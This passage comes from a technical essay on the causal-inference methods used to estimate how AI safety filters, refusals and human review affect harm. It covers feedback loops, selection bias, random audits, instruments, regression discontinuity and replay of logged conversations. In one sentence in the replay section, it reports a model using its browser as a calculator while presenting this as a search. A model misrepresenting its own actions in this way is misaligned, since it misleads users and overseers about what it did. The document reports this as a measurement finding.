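| Intervention ⇄ harm | Z | Fails |
| Harm → review → retrained model → harm | Harm | Fails |

### A loop that ends before the intervention

An account's trust score and its user's requests may influence each other for months before the company introduces a filter. A low score restricts what the user can do, which changes the requests, and the new requests change the score. Suppose the score and the requests also influence whether the filter applies, how much harm follows, and whether anyone reviews the account.

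Adjusting for both covariates then meets the conditions, with L and Z⁻ empty. Condition 1 holds because every path from I_X to a covariate contains a collider, either at X (I_X → X ← score) or at harm (I_X → X → Y ← score). For condition 2, X blocks the path I_X → X → Y because its arrow leads to a different loop component. Every other path from I_X to Y goes from X back to one of the covariates, which blocks the path because its arrow into X leaves the loop. The covariates block the paths between review and harm for the same reason.

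The loop can still mislead an analyst who relies on d-separation. Suppose now that the team responsible for an account affects both its trust score and its filter, while the user's hidden intent affects both past requests and later harm:

filter ← team → score ⇄ requests ← intent → harm

The part of this graph from team to intent has the same form as the earlier example of model versions and user intent. Team and intent are independent, so the raw comparison is correct. Adjusting for the score and the requests makes them dependent, even though d-separation implies that they remain independent. A filter that does nothing could then appear to prevent harm.

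### A loop between harm and later requests

Suppose the company assigns the filter by risk level and keeps each account's setting fixed for a month. During that time, harmful answers encourage users to make more risky requests, which lead to more harm. Y is the number of harmful incidents per account, and reviewers choose accounts by their original risk level.

Adjusting for Z identifies the effect of X on Y. I_X and Z are independent because every path between them contains a collider at X or in the loop. Conditioning on X blocks I_X → X → Y because the arrow from X enters the loop from outside. Conditioning on Z blocks I_X → X ← Z → Y for the same reason, and it also separates review from harm.

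The adjustment formula gives the effect after the feedback has settled. *Equilibrium Causal Games* (Dadgostari and Nazemi, 2026) gives a linear example in which the treatment's direct effect is 1 and the loop's two arrows have strengths 0.5 and 0.6. Each round of feedback adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 times what the previous round added, so the settled effect is 1/(1 − 0.3) ≈ 1.43. Adjusting for the confounder recovers this value, while the unadjusted comparison gives 2.14.

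With the sign reversed, these figures could describe a filter. Within a risk level, and leaving out constants,

- Y = −X + 0.5R + noise
- R = 0.6Y + noise

The filter directly prevents one incident per month. Once the feedback has settled, it prevents 1.43 per month. Later requests (R) predict harm (Y) well, but adjusting for them as well changes the estimated effect to −0.74 incidents per month if the two noise terms are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. This is neither the direct effect nor the settled effect, because R is partly a consequence of Y.

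### Review triggered by later requests

Now suppose reviewers choose accounts based on their later requests, which adds the arrow R → S to the graph. Adjustment then fails, even though the loop is unchanged.

Condition 3 requires the analyst to condition on R, the only variable between harm and review. Conditioning on R separates them because the arrow from R to S leaves the loop. But R can't belong to Z⁺ under condition 1, because the filter influences R through harm. It can't belong to Z⁻ under condition 2 either, because R and Y influence each other directly and no third variable makes them independent. Adding variables to L doesn't fix either problem.

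In the linear example, an analyst who includes R anyway and weights by its distribution in all traffic gets −0.74 again. If reviewers read every account whose later requests exceed some threshold, leaving R out gives an estimate between −0.74 and −1.43. This estimate gets closer to −0.74 as the reviewers become more selective.

The effect is still identified if the company knows X, Z and R for all accounts. Adjusting for Z would be valid if every account had a label, and R separates review from harm. Combining these facts gives

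P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z) Σ_r P(r | x, z) P(y | x, z, r, S=1)

This has the same form as Hafer and Marx's formula. In the example, the filter lowers R by 0.86, and each unit of R predicts 0.81 more incidents among accounts with the same filter setting. The difference in R contributes −0.69, and adding this to −0.74 gives the correct −1.43.

So this loop defeats adjustment but not identification. Adjustment uses one set of weights for both policies, and the effect here requires two.

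### The intervention inside the loop

A different kind of failure occurs when harm influences the intervention. Let X be a filter's strictness in a given week and Y the amount of harm, both measured from their usual levels. Staff tighten the filter by one step for each extra unit of harm, and each step prevents half a unit:

- X = Y + U_X
- Y = −0.5X + U_Y

The noise terms U_X and U_Y are independent and have equal variance.

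Condition 2 fails because of the path I_X → X → Y. X is the only variable between I_X and Y, and conditioning on it doesn't block the path because X and Y are in the same loop component. Adding covariates can't help because none of them lies on the path. Intuitively, a strict filter is evidence of a bad week when it appears in the logs but not when somebody has imposed it.

Solving the equations gives

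- X = (U_X + U_Y)/1.5
- Y = (U_Y − 0.5U_X)/1.5

The covariance of X and Y is a quarter of the variance of X, so a regression of harm on strictness has a slope of +0.25. An analyst would conclude that the filter causes harm, although each added step of strictness prevents half a unit of harm.

### Setting a level or changing a rule

A company could make the filter stricter in two ways, and they have different effects.

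It could take the decision away from staff and hold the filter one step above its usual level. This intervention is do(X=1), and it lowers average harm by 0.5.

Alternatively, it could raise the baseline by one step and let staff keep responding to harm. As harm falls, staff loosen the filter a little, so the filter settles only 0.67 steps above its usual level. Average harm falls by 0.33. Dadgostari and Nazemi call this a shift intervention because it adds a constant to the equation for X and leaves the feedback loop in place.

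A company needs the effect of setting X if it plans to apply a fixed filter to all traffic, and the effect of the shift if it plans to change the baseline in a system that will keep reacting. To lower average harm by one unit, it would have to fix the filter two steps above normal or raise the baseline by three steps. If it used the −0.5 to plan a change of baseline, it would raise the baseline by only two steps and achieve two thirds of the reduction it expected.

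Harm also varies more from week to week with the fixed filter, because nobody tightens it in a bad week. The standard deviation of weekly harm is about a third higher than with the responsive rule. A company that worries most about its worst weeks might prefer the responsive rule, even if both policies give the same average harm.

Changing how strongly staff respond is also a separate decision. In this example, doubling their response leaves average harm unchanged but reduces the standard deviation of harm by a quarter.

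### Why the logs cannot reveal the effect

Unlike the loop with later requests, this one rules out identification as well as adjustment. If the noise is normally distributed, all three models in the table produce the same distribution of strictness and harm.

| Effect of one step on harm | Staff response to one unit of harm | Variance of U_X | Variance of U_Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
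| 0 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| +0.25 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.50 |

The filter prevents harm in one model, does nothing in another and causes harm in the third. The effect of raising the baseline also differs. An analyst who knew that the noise terms had equal variances could rule out the two wrong models, but a company would rarely know this.

Dadgostari and Nazemi prove a general version of this result for linear loops with normal noise, in which every variable influences every other and nothing outside the loop influences it. For almost all coefficient values, the effect of one variable in the loop on another is not identified. In one of their three-variable examples, two stable models have the same covariances, but the effect of one variable on another is 0.218 in one model and −1.352 in the other.

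Forré and Mooij reach a similar rule of thumb by extending the standard identification algorithm to models with cycles. This algorithm can find formulas that adjustment misses. It groups variables that share a loop or a hidden cause, and it usually fails to find a formula when the cause and the effect lie in the same loop component. They don't claim that the algorithm finds every identifiable effect, so its failure doesn't prove that an effect is not identifiable. The three models do prove this for the filter.

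Extra information can make the effect identifiable. Dadgostari and Nazemi consider instruments, which come from outside the loop and directly influence only one of its equations, and noise that isn't normally distributed. If at most one of the two noise terms in the filter example were normal, two candidate models would remain: the true one, and one in which each step of strictness adds one unit of harm and staff loosen the filter by two steps for each extra unit of harm. If staff and users responded in turn, the swings in the second model would keep growing, so an analyst who knew that the loop settles could rule it out. This argument depends heavily on the noise not being normal, and a weekly average over thousands of conversations is likely to look close to normal.

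Many loops fall between these extremes, with a few missing arrows or a partial instrument. Dadgostari and Nazemi do not determine exactly which effects can be identified in such loops.

The problem is harder if the company doesn't measure the variables in the loop directly. Suppose a one-unit increase in either of two hidden quantities raises the other by t units, with t between 0 and 1. The company has two scores, each equal to one quantity minus t times the other. The subtraction cancels the feedback exactly, so the scores look like two independent variables whatever the value of t. This example is contrived, but Dadgostari and Nazemi prove that the problem is general in stable linear models. If the company knows neither the loop's arrows nor how the scores combine the hidden variables, it can't learn anything about the strength of the feedback from passive data. Shifting baselines doesn't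 help either. The company would have to take control of individual variables in the loop, usually all of them.

### Review inside the loop

Reviewing conversations can also change the system that produces harm. Suppose a company gives each of its many business customers its own version of the model. Staff review conversations from customers with a lot of harm and retrain those customers' models on what they find. This creates the loop harm → review → retrained model → harm.

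Condition 3 fails because harm influences review directly. Recording a variable between them would not help. If harm led to review only through complaints, conditioning on complaints would not block the path harm → complaints → review, because complaints and review would both be in the loop. In the case where later requests triggered review, conditioning on R could block the path only because review was outside the loop.

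If the review decision is yes/no, the equations may also lack the unique solution that the theorem requires. For example, if reviewing a customer lowers harm so much that the customer no longer qualifies for review, neither decision satisfies the equations.

The company may be able to avoid both problems by selecting records for review at random, at a rate it records for each customer. Harm would influence this rate, and the rate would influence retraining, but S lies outside the loop as long as no single record noticeably changes the retrained model. The rate then separates S from harm. Adjustment still fails because the intervention influences the rate. However, the formula with treatment-specific weights applies again, with the review rate in place of later requests.

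### Choosing covariates from data

These adjustment formulas assume that the analyst can draw the graph. Garcez Vicente and colleagues instead study a method for searching the data for a valid adjustment set, and prove that it still works when the covariates form cycles.

The method searches for a variable W and a set Z such that W is associated with Y given Z, but independent of Y given both Z and X. If X is the filter and Y is harm, W might be an outage that switched the filter off for some accounts. If outages predict harm given Z, but not once we also condition on the filter, then Z blocks the backdoor paths and the filter affects harm. A second rule detects when there is no effect. If neither rule applies, the independences in the data are compatible with both an effect and no effect.

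The proof relies on a pre-treatment assumption that the intervention can influence only harm and that harm can influence nothing else in the graph. This permits loops among earlier covariates but excludes the other four cases in the table.

The assumption matters because the first rule can give wrong answers when the intervention is in a loop, as Garcez Vicente and colleagues prove. Suppose the filter and current requests influence each other and both influence harm. Given the requests, an outage predicts harm through the filter, but it no longer does once we also condition on the filter. The rule therefore leads us to adjust for the requests, even though the filter changes them.

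Their experiments used synthetic data from randomly generated graphs with 8 to 250 variables, some of them hidden. Estimates improved with sample size and had smaller relative errors in graphs with cycles than in graphs without them, but fewer of the recommended adjustment sets were valid in the cyclic graphs. The researchers have no explanation for this combination, so it is too early to conclude that cycles make the task easier.

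The method allows for hidden confounders but not for selective review. In *Local Constraint-Based Causal Discovery under Selection Bias*, Versteeg, Zhang and Mooij (2022) allow for cycles, hidden confounders and selection, but they aim to find out only whether one variable influences another, not how much. They show that under selection, independence tests on three variables can never establish that influence, even if the analyst knows that one of the variables was set from outside, but that certain patterns among four variables can.

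They applied these patterns to measurements of gene activity in cells grown over many generations. The fastest-growing cells come to dominate these samples, which selects for fitness much as a review queue selects for risk. One version of the method performed well across several datasets. A company could use such patterns to check for an arrow in its graph, but it would still need an adjustment formula to estimate the effect.

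### Effects within the reviewed population

Sometimes a company only wants to know how an intervention works in the kind of conversation that gets reviewed. Chen, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection*, show how to build a model of that population alone, even if the original model has cycles. Their conditioning operation has three steps:

1. Merge any unobserved factors that become dependent among the selected cases.
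2. Replace the distribution of the unobserved factors with their distribution among the selected cases.
3. Remove the selection variable by substituting its equation into the others.

They illustrate it with a mechanic who only sees cars that failed to start. A car starts if its battery is charged and its starter works, and the two fail independently. But among the cars in the workshop, a charged battery implies a broken starter. The conditioned model includes this dependence and correctly predicts how many of these cars would start if the mechanic charged every battery.

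In a graph, this operation adds a double-headed arrow between variables that selection has made dependent. Analysts already use such arrows for hidden common causes. The operation lets them draw one without knowing whether a common cause, selection or both produced the dependence. They can then apply the usual tools, including σ-separation, to the new graph.

The operation describes the effect among reviewed conversations, not the effect for all traffic. In the running example, where reviewers choose conversations by risk, the effect is −17.1 percentage points among reviewed conversations and −2.9 points overall.

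It also requires care when the intervention influences review, as it does when later requests trigger review or when review is part of the loop. Suppose a stricter instruction lowers a reply's detail score by 2 points. Each point of detail adds 1 point to a harm score, and the instruction also lowers the harm score directly by 1 point. Reviewers read only replies with a detail score of exactly 5. There are now two ways to define the effect among reviewed conversations:

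- **Select, then intervene.** Take the conversations reviewed without the instruction and ask what would have happened to them with it. Detail falls by 2 points, so harm falls by 3.
- **Intervene, then select.** Apply the instruction to all traffic, let reviewers choose replies with a score of 5, and compare them with the replies they would have chosen without the instruction. Both groups have the same detail score, so harm differs by only 1 point.

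The example follows one from Chen and colleagues, with invented figures. The conditioned model gives the 3-point figure, which describes a fixed set of conversations, while the 1-point figure compares two different sets. Chen and colleagues prove that the order of conditioning and intervening makes no difference when the intervention doesn't influence selection. When it does, they mark it as a variable on which the analyst should not intervene in the conditioned model. They also show that, in general, no ordinary structural causal model can reproduce what reviewers would see after an intervention that influences selection.

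## Changes to data collection that make the effect identifiable

If a company's logs don't identify the effect, the company can change how it assigns the intervention and how it chooses conversations for review. Most of these changes fix only one problem, so a company will often need to combine two.

### Random audits

In a random audit, reviewers read conversations drawn at random, with probabilities that the company sets and records. Condition 3 of the selection-backdoor criterion fails when harm triggers review. The audit fixes this by removing the arrow from Y to S, since harm can't influence a random draw.

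Let φᵢ be the chance that conversation i enters the audit, and let Rᵢ = 1 if it does. Among the n conversations with a given treatment, the estimated harm rate is

(1/n) Σ Rᵢ Yᵢ / φᵢ

This is inverse probability weighting with probabilities the company knows exactly. The estimate, averaged over all possible draws, equals the true rate, whatever causes the harm.

If a coin toss decides who gets the intervention, the difference between the two groups' harm rates estimates the effect. In the running example, the rates are 5.8% without the intervention and 2.9% with it. The company needs about 770 audited conversations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. If the system keeps targeting risky requests, the analyst also has to adjust for risk, and the total rises from about 1,540 audits to about 1,900. The audit doesn't remove hidden confounding,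 so in the example where account history influenced the filter, the audited estimate would still show a benefit of 0.4 percentage points instead of 2.9.

Rarer harms require more audits. If every harm rate were a hundred times lower, each group would need about 81,000 audits, and nearly all of them would find no harm. The company can reduce the number by auditing risky conversations more often and giving each of them less weight. In the example, drawing 30% of the audits from high-risk conversations instead of 10% cuts the requirement from 770 to about 440 per group. The risk score doesn't have to be accurate for this to work. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the same point about audits that group a model's outputs by its stated confidence. Those audits are valid because cases are drawn at random within each confidence group, and even a miscalibrated score helps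 if it separates cases with different error rates.

The company can also keep its ordinary review queue, count all the harm reviewers find there, and use the random audit only to estimate the harm they missed. Under harm-driven review, where reviewers read 50% of harmful conversations and 1% of harmless ones, about 380 audits per group would then be enough. The company has to know which conversations were reviewed through the queue, but not why they were selected.

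*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the random audits that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. The system samples posts with probabilities that rise with their number of views and their risk score, and a small constant added to the score gives every post some chance of selection. If the score becomes less accurate, the confidence intervals widen, but reweighting the sampled posts still prevents bias. The resulting estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, which suggests that counting reports would be a poor substitute.

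### Audits that correct an AI judge

At Pinterest, a language model labels the sampled posts about 15 times faster than a human-only process and at less than a tenth of the cost. False positives are the main danger when harms are rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of posts break a rule and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, about half of the posts it flags are false positives.

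A human audit can correct such errors. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, estimate the average outcome as

(1/n) Σ [ mᵢ + (Rᵢ/φᵢ)(Yᵢ − mᵢ) ]

Here mᵢ is the predicted chance of harm in conversation i, based on the judge's verdict and other logged information, and Yᵢ is the human label. The first term averages the predictions over all conversations. The second adds an estimate of their average error, computed from the audited conversations. The sum is unbiased even if the predictions are bad, provided the model that makes them was trained on other conversations. Better predictions make it more precise.

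Suppose the judge misses 10% of harmful conversations without a warning and 40% of those with one, and never flags a harmless one. The measured harm rates would be 5.2% without a warning and 1.7% with one. The audit would find missed harm in another 0.6% and 1.2% of conversations, which brings the estimates back to 5.8% and 2.9%. The usual formula calls for about 160 audits per group, but it is unreliable here because those audits would contain only one or two missed harms in each group. Farahat describes the same difficulty with AI-labelled job postings, where a random sample of 250 contains only about 18 misses, and recommends focusing the audit on unflagged cases where misses are likely.

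Measuring the judge's errors once and reusing the figures takes less work but is risky. Ameur and colleagues simulated a comparison of four AI agents in which the judge made different errors on each agent's transcripts. Estimates corrected with the reused figures were off by up to 24.5 percentage points, and the resulting ranking of the four agents was wrong in all 250 attempts. With random audits, the largest bias was below 0.3 points.

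Analysts also have to decide in advance when to stop reviewing cases. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits in which an analyst checked the result after every case. The usual 95% intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. A method designed for continuous checking raised this to 99.5%, but its intervals were wider. The method assumes that the true rate stays constant, so it could fail while users are still adapting to a filter.

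Audits take reviewers' time and reduce users' privacy, because people read conversations that nobody had flagged. If some users have opted out of human review, the estimate covers only those who haven't. Random selection doesn't correct reviewers' mistakes, so reviewers should judge harm without seeing the intervention where possible.

### Randomising the intervention

Assigning the intervention by coin toss removes all confounding, including any from intent that nobody logged, and guarantees positivity.

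Randomising the intervention does not remove selection bias if the review process stays the same. Suppose the company assigns the intervention to a random half of 100,000 conversations. Under harm-driven review, the harm rate among reviewed conversations is 59.9% with the intervention and 75.5% without it, a difference of −15.6 points, when the true difference is −2.9. Under intervention-sensitive review, where reviewers find far more of the harm in treated conversations than in untreated ones, the rates are 57.3% and 38.1%. The intervention would then appear to raise harm by 19 points, even with random assignment and thousands of correct labels.

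The experiment therefore needs random audits in both groups, or an outcome that the company can measure for all traffic. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) describes a cheaper compromise for platforms that run many experiments. The platform calibrates an automatic score against language-model labels, uses the score in every experiment, and keeps checking it against new labels. These checks are essential for a safety intervention because the intervention may change the score's errors as well as the harm.

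### Turns, users or periods

With feedback, the effect the company estimates depends on what it randomises. The following results are for the two-turn example, in which a first intervention raises the share of high-risk second requests from 30% to 60%.

| Unit of randomisation | What the experiment compares | Effect on second-turn harm |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | The second intervention on or off, after a random first turn | −9.6 points |
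| User | Every turn on or every turn off for one user | −1.0 point |
| Period | Every turn on or every turn off for all users | −1.0 point, plus effects of retraining and shared workarounds |

Each figure is a correct answer to a different question. Randomising by turn shows whether to intervene now, given what has already happened. In the same experiment, the first intervention raises second-turn harm from about 10% to 19% when the second intervention is randomised. The analyst can use the g-formula to combine these results and recover the effect of an always-on policy. But only a quarter of two-turn conversations follow that policy by chance, and only one in 1,024 ten-turn conversations does, so randomising by user is much more efficient for long conversations.

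Randomising by user misses feedback that passes between users through retraining or shared workarounds. Randomising by week captures that feedback but leaves very few units. Suppose the weekly harm rate normally varies with a standard deviation of one point, and the filter lowers it by 1.45 points once workarounds have spread. To detect that effect, the company would need about nine weeks with the filter and nine without, even if it labelled every conversation. It would also need gaps between them, because a workaround that users learn in one week doesn't disappear the next. Separate regions or business customers may be better units if they have little contact with each other.

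Comparing the weeks before and after a launch is much weaker, because marketing, media coverage and seasonal demand change at the same time as a new model arrives (*Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, 2026).

### Random changes to the filter

If staff are unwilling to randomize all decisions about a filter, they can still add a small random amount to its strictness and otherwise respond to events as usual. The added amount then serves as an instrument because it comes from outside the feedback loop.

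In the linear loop example, staff tighten the filter by one step for each extra unit of harm, and each step prevents half a unit. Ordinary regression gave +0.25 instead of −0.5. With a random amount r, the equations become

- X = Y + r + U_X
- Y = −0.5X + U_Y

Once the loop settles, each unit of r raises strictness by 0.67 and lowers harm by 0.33. Dividing the change in harm by the change in strictness gives −0.33/0.67 = −0.5, the true effect. Desai and colleagues prove that this ratio equals the true effect in any linear feedback system if the injected signal is unrelated to the other disturbances.

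This repairs the failure that no covariate could fix, when harm influences the intervention. It relies on two further assumptions, called exclusion and linearity.

Exclusion means r affects harm only through the filter's strictness. It would fail if staff watched more closely whenever the filter changed. If this extra attention directly prevented 0.1 units of harm per unit of r, the estimate would be −0.67 instead of −0.5. Exclusion could also fail if a stricter filter sent more conversations to reviewers and the company measured harm from their findings. The harm figures should therefore come from random audits.

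Linearity means that each step of strictness prevents the same amount of harm. If the first steps help more than later ones, the ratio is an average over the steps that the random changes covered. It doesn't show what would happen if the company switched the filter off.

The method disrupts the service very little but needs a lot of data. If r varies as much from week to week as the other disturbances, the company would need about 70 weeks of data for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. It could collect that much data sooner by making independent random changes for many business customers, as long as each customer has a separate feedback loop.

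An instrument is often more practical for individual requests. Suppose the system randomly sets each request's threshold to 0.6 or 0.7. The draw changes whether a request is filtered only if its score falls between the two. If these requests make up 5% of traffic, and the filter cuts their harm rate from 10% to 5%, the lower threshold reduces overall harm by 0.25 points and filters an extra 5% of requests. Dividing the change in harm by the change in the share filtered gives the correct effect for requests in the band, −5 points. Reviewers only need to audit requests in the band, so about 430 audits per threshold are enough.

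### Regression discontinuity

Researchers can use regression discontinuity even when a fixed threshold violates positivity. It assumes that cases just above and just below the threshold are nearly alike, and it needs no experiment.

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) applied regression discontinuity to 412 million Facebook comments from June to August 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold, and it deleted those above a higher threshold and warned the user. For each user and each thread, the researchers took the first comment that scored within 0.05 of a threshold and tracked what happened next.

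The threshold didn't fully determine which comments were deleted, because user reports could lead to deletion below it and other systems could exempt comments above it. So the researchers divided the jump in the outcome at the threshold by the jump in the probability of deletion. This is the same instrumental-variable ratio as before, and the instrument is which side of the threshold a comment falls on.

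The effects of deletion were large. The thread results below cover threads with at most 20 earlier comments, and the user results cover people with no recent violations.

| Outcome | Average just below the threshold | Effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Later comments in the thread | 27.7 | −13.2 |
| Later hidings and deletions in the thread | 1.5 | −0.95 |
| User's comments and posts over 7 days | 13 | −4.6 |
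| Hidings and deletions of the user's comments over 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 |

Some of the fall in rule-breaking reflects the fall in commenting, but probably not all. Over 28 days, the drop in users' activity was no longer significant, but hidings and deletions were still down by 0.19 per user. Deletion also reduced rule-breaking by other people in the short threads. Hiding had no detectable effect on users or threads.

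These local effects apply only to comments near the threshold whose treatment depended on which side they fell, and not to the worst comments, which lie far above it. The comparison is between deletion and hiding, because Facebook already hid most comments just below the deletion threshold. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that deletion might have a larger effect compared with leaving the comment visible.

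A company that uses this method on its own filter has to check that nothing else changes at the threshold. If the same threshold also determines which conversations go to reviewers, the chance of a harm label jumps there too. Users can also bias the comparison by rewording refused requests until they just get through. Requests just below the threshold would then include many from unusually determined users, and an unexplained cluster of requests there would be a warning sign.

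More recently, *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reported two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, each with 100,000 users. The 2022 trial hid comments only after someone had reported them, and cut views of offensive comments by 12%. The second, which began in November 2023, scored content as soon as users created it and cut views of offensive posts by 95%. Neither trial found a significant change in how often people visited or what they posted. The only other significant effect was in the second trial, where the average toxicity of the comments people viewed fell slightly.

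The trials agree with Facebook's result for hiding, but they are weaker evidence about offensive posting than their size suggests. Grüning and Katsaros could reliably detect effects of 0.02 standard deviations. In the second trial, offensive comments were so rare that an effect of that size was roughly half the average number per user, so the filter could have reduced them by a third without the trial reliably detecting it. The trials also randomised the filter by reader, which changed what people in the treated group saw, while authors in both groups lost the same part of their audience. They therefore tested whether seeing less offensive content makes people write less of it, not whether losing readers does.

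### Replaying logged conversations

A company can also generate the missing replies itself. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this for new models. OpenAI draws a random sample of user messages from recent traffic, keeps each conversation up to that message, and has the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

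To evaluate a stricter instruction, the company would generate two replies to each message, one with the instruction and one without, and the grader would read every reply. This removes selective review, and it also removes targeting because every message gets both treatments.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with what happened after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments of GPT-5-series models. For kinds of disallowed content whose frequency changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused problems before. The typical forecast of a rate was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

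That is a large error for measuring an intervention that halves harm. Some of it should cancel when both replies come from the same simulation, but the published comparisons don't test this. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 in which the model used its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, but the actual rate was 35.2. Forecasts for GPT-5.4 were also no better on average than assuming no change from the previous model, because many rates barely changed.

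Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real systems. Williams and colleagues estimate that a perfect simulation would have reduced the worst error to a factor of about 2.5. They have since fixed one suspected cause, a difference in how the simulation sampled replies. For coding agents, a second model imitates the tools. When it had enough information about the original session, another model could hardly tell the simulated transcripts from real ones.

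Replay covers less than a live experiment. The study included only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and it excluded business accounts and conversations with attachments. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Outside researchers can replay public conversations instead, but Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents than for other kinds.

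More fundamentally, replay covers only the next reply. In the two-turn example, 30% of second turns replayed from a period without the intervention would still be high-risk, so the intervention would appear to cut second-turn harm from 13.4% to 6.7%, a fall of 6.7 points instead of 1.0. Williams and colleagues call their method a single-turn approximation and say that simulating more turns brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments. But those experiments were on new model versions, which may change users' behaviour much less than a refusal does.

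### A small experiment with a simulator

A grader can judge whether a reply looks dangerous, but not always whether it led to harm. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that combining a simulator with a small randomised experiment can identify the effect on real outcomes. The simulator shows how often each version of the system produces each kind of reply, and the experiment shows how often replies of that kind lead to harm.

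In their notation, adapted to an intervention a, a request x and a reply m, the expected harm is

E[Y | do(a), x] = Σ_m P_sim(m | x, a) E[Y | x, m, experiment]

The logs don't appear in the formula. They can make the estimate more precise but aren't needed for identification.

In the earlier example, the instruction cuts the share of detailed replies from 20% to 10%, and 25% of detailed replies and 1% of others lead to harm. The simulator can measure the shares of detailed replies as precisely as the company likes, without anyone labelling harm, so the experiment only has to estimate the harm rates for the two kinds of reply. Combining the shares with these rates gives the correct overall harm rates of 5.8% without the instruction and 3.4% with it. About 170 audited conversations would be enough to detect the difference, compared with nearly 2,400 in an experiment without a simulator.

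The theorem needs five assumptions:

1. The experiment assigns the intervention at random.
2. The simulator reproduces the real system's replies, and the experiment contains replies of every kind that it produces.
3. Given the request, the reply and the user's hidden state, outcomes follow the same pattern in the logs, the experiment and the full deployment.
4. Given the request and the intervention, the user's hidden state doesn't influence the reply.
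5. The experiment's requests are representative of all traffic.

The causal graph also requires the intervention to affect harm only through the reply, so a warning displayed beside the reply would have to count as part of it. The experiment's labels have to come from random audits, because selective review would bias the harm rates.

The logs help mainly when the experiment is very small. In a summarisation test with real model outputs but simulated logs and experiments, Jin and Syrgkanis measured how far each method's recommendations fell short of the best choice. With 20 experimental labels and 2,000 log records, the shortfall was 0.0170 using the experiment alone and 0.0128 with the best method that used the logs. With 200 labels, the experiment alone did slightly better, at 0.0121.

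Assumption 4 is reasonable for a single reply, because the user can affect the reply only through the request. It fails over several turns, because the user's intent affects later requests, and through them later replies, even when we know the first request and the intervention. Jin and Syrgkanis therefore limit their result to single-round use.

### Simulated users who change between versions

A company can replay a longer conversation by having a language model play the user. It can give the same simulated user both versions of the system, so the comparison resembles a controlled experiment.

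*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows why it may not be one. A short description, such as "a 30-year-old man", leaves most of the person unspecified, and the model fills in the rest from the conversation, which includes the intervention. If a health coach uses technical language, the model may start to play a serious athlete, while one that uses plainer language may lead it to play someone less active, so the two versions of the coach would be talking to different people.

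In a safety test with simulated users, a refusal might lead the model to play someone with harmful intent, because such people receive more refusals in its training data. Suppose the model does this in 30% of conversations after a refusal and 10% after an answer, and that 40% of users with harmful intent and 2% of others cause harm. The test would then show a harm rate of 13.4% after a refusal and 5.8% after an answer, even if refusals had no effect on real users.

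Lin and colleagues test for this problem by asking simulated users about things the intervention couldn't have changed, such as their race or citizenship. If the answers differ between versions, the simulated people have changed. Such differences appeared across several families of models, in opinion surveys and in conversations about books and films.

Adding details to the description often helped, most reliably when they related directly to the intervention and the outcome. In some survey simulations, general details such as income and education at first made the problem worse. For a safety test, the company should probably specify the user's intent. It would then have to know how common each kind of intent is among real users, which was missing from its logs.

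### Withholding protection at random

Randomising a safety intervention leaves some people without it. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say this makes experiments on moderation difficult, since unmoderated content may harm others and malicious users could exploit the randomisation. For example, if the system exempts 5% of requests at random, a user who sends the same request ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one through. Randomising by account prevents this, although a determined user can open more accounts.

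Before starting the experiment, evaluators can estimate how much harm it would cause. In the running example, 770 unprotected conversations would lead to about 45 cases of harm, about 22 more than if they had been protected. The number of extra cases stays about the same when harm is rarer, because the experiment has to be larger. If all the rates were a hundred times lower, it would need 81,000 unprotected conversations and cause about 23 extra cases. Auditing many more protected conversations than unprotected ones could reduce the number of extra cases to about 15.

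One response is to randomise only near the threshold, so that the most dangerous requests are always protected. Randomising between 0.6 and 0.7 would still be expected to lead to about 22 additional cases. This experiment would test the filter on the requests where the company is least sure that filtering is worthwhile, since the filter also blocks many harmless ones, but it wouldn't measure the filter's effect on more dangerous requests.

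Another option is to compare two protective versions, such as a warning and a refusal. Everyone is protected, but the experiment measures only the difference between the versions, and detecting a small difference takes a large sample. If one version halves harm and the other cuts it by 40%, each group needs about 14,400 audits. The weaker version would lead to about 84 more cases of harm than the stronger one, nearly four times the extra harm in the original experiment. This can still be justified if the company doesn't know which version is better, because it might otherwise have given everyone the weaker one.

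The objection is weakest when the company is changing its protection anyway. It can introduce a new filter for randomly chosen users first, as Nextdoor did, so nobody loses protection they already had. It can also relax an overcautious filter for a random half of users first, which exposes fewer people than relaxing it for everyone at once. Audit methods that allow continuous checking would let the company stop the experiment as soon as the result is clear.

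Independent ethical review is sensible, but it has to happen before users are randomised. Yale's ethics board approved both Nextdoor studies, but the approvals are dated after users had enrolled, so the board presumably assessed the researchers' use of the data and not the decision to randomise.

None of these responses would justify an experiment on harms such as help with a biological weapon, because even one extra case is too many. For those harms, the company has to rely on replay in a closed system, which can measure how dangerous the replies are but not whether anyone acts on them.
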